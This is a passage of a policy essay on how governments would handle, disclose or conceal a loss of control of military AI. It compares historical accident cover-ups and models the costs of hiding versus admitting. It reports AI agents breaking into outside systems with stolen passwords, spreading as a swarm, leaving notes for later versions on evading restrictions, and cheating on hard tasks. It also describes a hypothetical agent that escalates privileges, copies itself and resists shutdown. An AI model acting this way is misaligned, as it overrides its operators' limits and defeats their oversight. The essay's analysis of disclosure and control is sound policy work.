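In the Australian case, Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported the prime minister's complaint that the company had taken too long on 24 September, 97 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency. Only this second period could count as concealment, and the records do not show whether anyone at OpenAI chose to delay or the warning moved slowly through the company. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it had bungled its response.

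The Australian government was responsible for part of the remaining two weeks. Information Age found that nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the government's AI and cybersecurity bodies heard about the email. In the messages, staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials wanted to control the timing of the announcement even though Australia was the victim and had little to be ashamed of.

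Anthropic began disclosing cases before it knew the full extent of the problem. It published the first in July and was still adding new ones in October. A drawback of publishing early is that each new report makes the earlier one look incomplete. *Australia Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ OpenAI Breach of Government Health Portal* (de Guzman, 2026) presents the Australian breach as one of a string of incidents.

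The order of the disclosures resembles what economists call "unravelling". Once Anthropic had announced that its models had entered real systems during tests, outsiders knew that other companies ran similar tests and kept similar logs. A company that stayed silent then seemed either to be hiding something or not to have checked. OpenAI had recorded the Australian incident within two weeks of Anthropic's first announcement, though no public evidence shows that one led to the other. The companies may also have looked for incidents at the same time because their models had reached similar abilities.

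Readers can infer little from these cases about how many incidents the companies missed or did not disclose. Each company searched its own logs and described its own models' behaviour, and outsiders can check the findings only where a model accessed someone else's computer.

### Why armed forces face less pressure

Every company case above involved an outsider. The Australian agency could have found the intrusion from its own records, and the Philadelphia police could have found the false tip from theirs, though both were unlikely to. A company that knows an outsider could discover a failure has a reason to disclose it first. By contrast, a targeting program that fails on a military network may affect nobody outside the armed forces, and the people who see it fail have sworn to keep secrets.

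Incident-reporting laws add to the difference, because they mostly leave military systems out:

- The European Union's AI Act gives the makers of "high-risk" systems no more than 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes matters of national defence.
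- California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models also sets a 15-day limit, but the duty falls on the companies that develop the models, not on the armed forces that use them. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

These exemptions probably explain less than they seem to. The California law covers incidents such as deaths, injuries and model thefts that lead to death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Australian or Philadelphia cases, so the law may not have required either report. If so, the companies were responding mainly to pressure from the people affected, from customers and from one another. Removing the military exemptions would not create any of that pressure, although it would at least make staying silent a breach of the rules.

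The American armed forces investigate their accidents but classify them mainly by injuries and the cost of damage, so an interception called off at the last minute does not count as an accident. Safety investigators also promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely. This helps the services learn from their mistakes but keeps many of the findings from the public.

Courts have revealed little about these failures. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case because the law bars claims that arise from combat, so the companies never had to explain the display in court. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

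Journalists and volunteers supply some of the information missing from official accounts. On 23 June 2025 an accident with a US Navy drone boat threw the captain of a support boat into the water. AI Incident Database (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, attributes the accident to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the drone boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. Reuters reported the accident that August, and the catalogue entry dates from a year after the accident. The loss of control was minor, and the public learned about it mainly from reporters' sources.

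Secrecy about such failures can also put civilians at risk. According to Ynet, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. If a military analyst finds a dangerous fault in a model that hospitals and power companies also use, the staff there need to know about it as much as the Chernobyl operators needed to know about the accident at Leningrad. When a company publishes a fault, the armed forces can read about it the same day, but they have no duty to disclose the faults they find.

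## What the record predicts for a state that loses control of military AI

No state is publicly known to have had a serious loss of control of a military AI system, so predictions about how a government would handle one have to start from accidents with older technologies and allow for how AI differs.

### Thirteen accidents compared

| Accident | Admission lag | Truth lag | What forced the admission |
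|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Nearly 32 years | Nearly 32 years | Political opening, after an exile's articles |
| Windscale, 1957 | Four days at most | A month for the main cause, 30 years for the full report | Contaminated milk |
| *Ticonderoga*, 1965 | More than 15 years | 23 years | A Pentagon list, then researchers using freedom of information |
| Palomares, 1966 | Days for the crash, 44 days for the missing bomb | More than 44 days | Reporters and a visible search |
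| Thule, 1968 | About a day | 27 years for Denmark's consent to the weapons | A crash that base workers knew about |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Less than a year, with a false cause | 13 years | American accusations, then a new leader |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Less than 3 days | More than a year | Fallout that foreigners were bound to detect |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Same day | 47 days for the main errors, 4 years for the ship's position | Iran's wreckage, then the ship's own tapes |
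| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | At once for the strike | About 3 months | Dead soldiers, then Army investigators |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Same day for the explosion, 2 days for the nuclear link | None yet | Radiation in a nearby city |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 3 days | Disputed | Foreign intelligence and a video |
| BrahMos, 2022 | 2 days | More than 5 months, and still disputed | Pakistan's radar and debris |
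| Okhotnik, 2024 | No formal admission | None | Nothing so far |

Officials admitted nine of these accidents within about a week, and in all nine cases outsiders either knew that something had happened or were about to find out. No government gave a substantially accurate account in less than about a month, except perhaps at Thule, where the main secret concerned Danish policy rather than the crash. A government that loses control of an AI system in public view will therefore probably admit it within days, but may take months or years to explain it.

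Accidents that governments hid successfully are missing from the list. Suppose a state has 40 accidents, half of them visible from outside. It admits the visible ones within a week, and only two of the others ever become known. A historian would find 22 accidents and conclude that the state promptly admitted 91 percent of its accidents, when the true figure is 50 percent.

The same bias makes recent decades look better than they were. Kyshtym and the *Ticonderoga* accident stayed secret for 32 and 23 years, so an accident that a government hid in 2010 might not surface until the 2030s. All four known accidents since 2019 happened where foreigners could see them, probably because any that they couldn't see are still secret. This bias matters for AI because a failure inside a military network, like the loss of a bomb in the Pacific, is harder for foreigners to see than a burning reactor.

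The record includes only accidents that came to light, so it cannot show what share of accidents governments conceal. It is more reliable as evidence of how people behaved in a known case. Chernobyl's managers misled Moscow, for example, and that would be true however many other accidents stayed hidden.

### How AI differs from reactors, germs and missiles

Nuclear weapons emit radiation that inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable method can detect a harmful tendency in an AI system before it causes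 harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of these systems cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. If a drone runs out of control, its wreckage may not show why control failed, as with the Okhotnik.

AI can also act faster than governments can talk. Pakistani radar followed the Indian missile for about seven minutes, and India said nothing for two days. A program may finish attacking a network in seconds. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, compares the problem to automated share trading. Trading programs have caused sudden crashes, and financial regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator could impose a pause on rival states, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

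Operators of military AI may not know that they have lost control. The staff at Chernobyl misjudged the damage, but they at least heard an explosion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hiding behaviour from oversight among the abilities an AI system would need to escape control. Less dramatic failures can also look like success. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the think tank where Scharre works, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks involved cheating, which an officer who saw only the results would have missed.

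Someone also has to combine the warning signs from different units. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels that starts at 0 for normal operation. Isolated incidents in working systems count as level 2, and a consistent pattern across different deployments counts as level 3. A defence ministry could have a level 3 problem while each unit believed it had seen an isolated incident.

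Software can keep running, restart or copy itself after an accident, unlike a missile that crashes or a cloud of spores that blows away. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 formed a swarm of 700. CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's systems, apparently telling future versions of itself how to get free of internal restrictions. Officials who cannot tell whether they have found every copy have a legitimate reason to delay announcing that the danger is over, but a weaker excuse for not disclosing the danger in the first place.

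The most dangerous difference is that an AI accident can look exactly like an attack. Swedish engineers who detected fallout from Chernobyl first suspected an accident at their own plant. But the agents that entered Hugging Face used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws, as a foreign spy would. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI may make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence, and adds that states have not made clear which actions involving AI they would treat as intolerable.

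Fighting makes all of this worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how, in a war zone, outsiders may not see that an AI system has gone rogue, may be unable to attribute the damage to it, and may have neither the access nor the authority to shut it down.

### Loose inside its owner's networks

Suppose a navy uses an AI agent to repair software on its own servers. The agent gives itself passwords it should not have, copies itself to machines outside its assignment, and keeps running after an operator tries to stop it. It never touches a foreign computer, so no rival can mistake the incident for an attack, and the basic cost model applies. With the earlier starting values, officials lose less by hiding the incident than by disclosing it, as long as the chance of exposure is below 60 percent.

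The chance that outsiders discover the agent grows while it stays active. If that chance is 5 percent each month, it reaches 46 percent within a year and 60 percent within about 18 months. The damage from silence also grows, but it affects the decision to disclose only if somebody reports it to the officials responsible. A commander who expects to fix the problem next week can put off disclosure for the same reason every week.

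The OpenAI case began in a similar way. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the tests. The models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. CNAS thinks OpenAI realised only then that its own models were responsible.

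OpenAI admitted on 21 July, ten days after the break-in, that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In a technical report on 26 August, the company conceded that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

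OpenAI's timeline is short by military standards, but it depended on a victim. In the navy's case there would be no Hugging Face.

The navy would still need people who understood the model, and many of them work for the company that built it. The navy would therefore probably tell a contractor about the loss of control, under a secrecy agreement, long before it told the public, and perhaps before it told the minister.

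### Acting on a rival's networks

Suppose the agent's job is to watch a rival's military networks, but it exceeds its orders and starts disabling them. The rival can trace the intrusion, at best, to the other country's armed forces.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might react to a similar crisis. Fifty current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers in four exercises in 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody could tell who or what was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best response depended on who was responsible, and that the main options were mutually exclusive. Players considered an attack by China an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted to work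 with China at once to lock down networks. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

The exercises show how valuable a credible explanation from a foreign government would have been, but not whether the players would have believed an explanation, because no foreign government offered one.

The cost model needs two more quantities to cover this case. M is the cost to the owner if the rival takes the event for an attack, and b is the chance that the rival believes an admission. If the owner hides the accident and the rival discovers it, the owner suffers M as well as A and K. If the owner admits the accident, it suffers A, and it still suffers M if the rival has noticed the intrusion and does not believe the explanation. The two expected costs are:

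Hiding: H + p(A + K + M)

Admitting: A + p(1 − b)M

Hiding is therefore cheaper when

p < (A − H) / (A + K + bM)

With A at 10, K at 5, H at 1 and M at 40, the threshold depends heavily on b.

| Chance that the rival believes an admission (b) | Hiding is cheaper when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.60 |

If a government sees a 30 percent chance that an accident will be discovered, hiding it carries an expected loss of 17.5. Admitting it carries an expected loss of 10 if the rival is certain to believe the admission, so the government should admit it. If there is only a 25 percent chance that the rival will believe it, the expected loss from admitting rises to 19, and hiding is slightly better. The danger of war therefore encourages honesty only to the extent that honesty can reduce that danger.

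The formula may understate the risk of admission for distrusted governments. It assumes that an admission does no extra harm if the rival would otherwise have missed the intrusion. But if the admission itself alerts the rival, and the rival disbelieves it, the owner has started the crisis. If admissions do alert the rival and b is 0.25, hiding does less expected harm than admitting until the chance of discovery reaches 71 percent.

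### Credibility before the accident

A rival has good reason to doubt a government that blames an intrusion on its AI, because a deliberate attacker could use the same excuse. Suppose the rival thinks that one in ten such intrusions is an accident, that every government that had an accident would say so, and that half of all attackers would also claim an accident. The claim then raises the rival's estimate of the probability of an accident from 10 percent to only about 18 percent.

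The rival's estimate that the intrusion was an accident rises further, to 69 percent, if the owner hands over logs and a way to block the agent, which perhaps one attacker in 20 would do. The same evidence would raise it to 95 percent if past dealings had already persuaded the rival that half of such intrusions were accidents, but the owner cannot create that history during a crisis.

Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The US government said the bombing was a targeting mistake, but many people in China have never believed it. An AI accident would meet the same suspicion, although the bombing resulted from a mistaken order rather than a loss of control.

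Scharre recommends "costly signals", such as spending on AI safety research and testing weapons before deployment. A government that did not care about accidents would be less likely to fund this work. States could also describe their testing procedures without revealing technical details. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* suggests that the United States and China should both test AI used in nuclear, military or crisis decisions for a bias towards escalation, and says they could do so without exchanging source code or classified data.

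Building trust between rival states takes time. The United States and China negotiated for more than a year before agreeing on a simple statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. A state that begins building trust only after its AI agent has entered a rival's network is too late. A government that expects not to be believed also has more reason to hide an accident, and each lie that is exposed makes its next admission harder to believe.

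### Six predictions

1. If the unit that runs the system also controls its logs, national leaders will learn about the loss of control late and in a milder version. Chernobyl's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact. Cases in which a unit promptly gave ministers an accurate account of its own failure would count against this.

2. If nothing shows outside, the government will stay silent for years. The Navy did so after the *Ticonderoga* lost its bomb. A defence ministry that voluntarily announced an undetectable failure within a few months would be a counterexample.

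3. If outsiders can see the effects but not the logs, officials will first blame an ordinary malfunction or enemy hacking. India blamed a technical malfunction for its stray missile, and a Russian general offered sabotage as an explanation for Sverdlovsk. An immediate statement that an AI had acted without orders, later confirmed by evidence, would count against this prediction.

4. If the accident could provoke a nuclear-armed rival, and the two governments are talking, leaders will tell the rival before the public. Yeltsin privately told Bush the truth about Sverdlovsk three months before he told Russians. That is thin support, because the accident was old and Yeltsin led a new state. India's silence in 2022 already counts against the prediction, and a similar silence between governments with a working AI channel would count more heavily.

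5. If allies, companies or other units use the same model, they will hear about its flaw late or in vague terms. Chernobyl's operators did not learn what the 1975 accident at Leningrad should have taught them. A full technical warning to every operator within days would be evidence the other way.

6. If the system had powers that the government had promised not to give a machine, the false explanation will last until the leadership changes. Sverdlovsk is the supporting case. A correction from the leaders who gave the false explanation, while they still had something to lose, would count against this.

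The prediction that leaders will learn of the loss of control late is the safest of these, because similar delays occurred in the Soviet Union, in the US Navy and at OpenAI. The prediction about private warnings is the weakest.

Cover stories about military AI will be harder to disprove than the Soviet claim that infected meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Stix and colleagues treat malfunction as a necessary condition for losing control of an AI system, and they include both simple software errors and "misalignment", in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A government that announced a "malfunction" would therefore be telling the truth without saying whether the system had broken down or had competently done something that nobody wanted. Other users of the same model would need to take very different precautions in each case.

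Blaming hackers is riskier than blaming a malfunction, because people will ask who the hackers were. A government that names a rival may face demands at home to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Officials who want calm will probably blame a malfunction or unidentified hackers.

### Secrecy in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at CNAS, argue in "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that AI accidents are most dangerous in China, where officials suppress bad news because reporting it could end their careers. The public then forgets past disasters, which they call "disaster amnesia", and so puts little pressure on anyone to improve safety. In the 1990s, at least a million people caught HIV through China's blood trade. Local officials hid the evidence for years, and many were later promoted.

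In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that whistleblowers have essentially no protection in China, and pointed to Covid, when the authorities harassed or detained doctors and journalists who raised the alarm. A later CNAS report (2024) similarly lists censorship of information about accidents among the reasons to worry about China.

This fits the evidence that autocracies under-reported Covid deaths and that Chinese officials manipulated accident figures when their promotion depended on them. It supports the prediction that Chinese leaders would hear about an AI accident late, but it is weaker support for the claim that the worst accident will happen in China. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that the United States also runs a high risk of serious failures because it leads in developing new AI. The best-known AI break-ins of 2026 involved American companies,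 though Chinese companies may have had incidents they did not disclose. The comparison also draws mostly on civilian disasters, which a free press can cover more easily than military ones. In the military case of the *Ticonderoga* bomb, American officers concealed the accident about as effectively as Chinese officials could have.

Chinese thinking on AI safety has also changed since 2023. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that it had become a higher priority for Beijing, although it remained tied to competition with other countries. In a Global Times commentary, a scholar at a Chinese international relations institute asks how the world can avoid AI's "Chernobyl moment" and calls for standard safety reports from leading companies, checks by outsiders, and quick decisions about who should make amends and face punishment after a serious accident. The reports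 would make concealment harder, but the threat of punishment could encourage it unless people who come forward promptly are treated more leniently.

### Haste and untested weapons

Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race in the usual sense, because AI made up about 0.7 percent of American defence spending in 2020. Military use has grown since then. His main worry, which applies at any level of spending, is that a government that believes it is racing may skip tests and deploy accident-prone systems.

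The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows how this can happen without AI. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Skipping tests makes both accidents and concealment more likely. An official who approved skipping them has more to lose from an honest inquiry, and engineers with few test results find it harder to explain what went wrong. Armed forces also treat accidents as part of the job. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. This familiarity can make officers less ashamed to report a failure, but it can also lead them to treat a warning about a new technology as another routine accident.

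### Sabotage between AI powers

A government might also hide an AI accident for fear that its rivals would sabotage the programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state racing to build an AI far more capable than people threatens its rivals because it could use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before either happens.

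A government that admitted losing control of a powerful military system would confirm to rivals that the second danger was real. If the threat of sabotage raised A from 10 to 20, the threshold for hiding would rise from 0.16 to 0.29, even if a rival were certain to believe the admission. But rivals might instead reserve sabotage for governments that they caught hiding such a failure, which would add 10 to K and lower the threshold from 0.16 to 0.14. Deterrence could therefore encourage either secrecy or candour, depending on whom rivals would sabotage. A rival that wanted honest warnings would have to convince governments in advance that it would not sabotage those that admitted a failure.

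The theory also makes it harder to establish why a system failed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the training of advanced AI is unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to disguise. A ministry whose system failed for internal reasons could sincerely suspect a foreign attack, and an official who knew there had been no attack could encourage the suspicion.

Critics question whether this deterrence would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it works only if the main powers share certain beliefs, including that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. It concludes that both sabotage and an unrestrained race could increase the risk of nuclear war, and does not say which is worse. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a decisive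 advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and should try to make deterrence more stable. Their argument concerns the most advanced AI projects, and a fault in a patrol drone would give a rival little reason to attack a data centre.

### Reasons to expect faster disclosure

Fear of retaliation is the strongest reason to expect a government to disclose a loss of control sooner than the historical cases suggest. It applies mainly when the AI system has reached a rival's networks or forces. Even then, the government may only need to tell the rival privately, and the public could still wait years to find out.

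Leaks would reach the public more directly. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead the development of AI and supply it to armed forces, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Company staff can change jobs, and they know journalists. CNAS reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

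An accident is more likely to be revealed when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. With 20 people it is about 18 percent. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a ministry would quickly limit the number of people who know. Staff with security clearances also risk prison if they talk, which most of the OpenAI employees did not.

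Rivals may notice the accident themselves. Drexel and Kelley want the United States to watch for safety problems in advanced Chinese AI laboratories, as it has done with Chinese reactors and biological laboratories. Better monitoring raises the chance of exposure, but the CIA knew about Kyshtym for years without telling the public. A rival that has broken into a military network to watch it has even more reason to keep quiet, because disclosing the accident could reveal its access.

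The need for outside help may matter more than it did in the past. In the RAND exercises, players thought the government would need AI companies to analyse a rogue system and the owners of affected networks to say what it was doing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues) reports that in similar exercises, governments depended on what the developer chose to share, and international negotiations moved too slowly during the crisis. Specific, practical information for the people most at risk proved more useful than broad warnings or silence.

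*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Foreign help is most valuable in the first kind, where an early warning could let other countries block a system before it spread. But a government has to recognise that it needs help and then accept it from people it may not trust. Soviet leaders refused French help after Chernobyl because they feared spying. A government would have much the same fear, with more reason, if foreign engineers asked for access to its military AI system.
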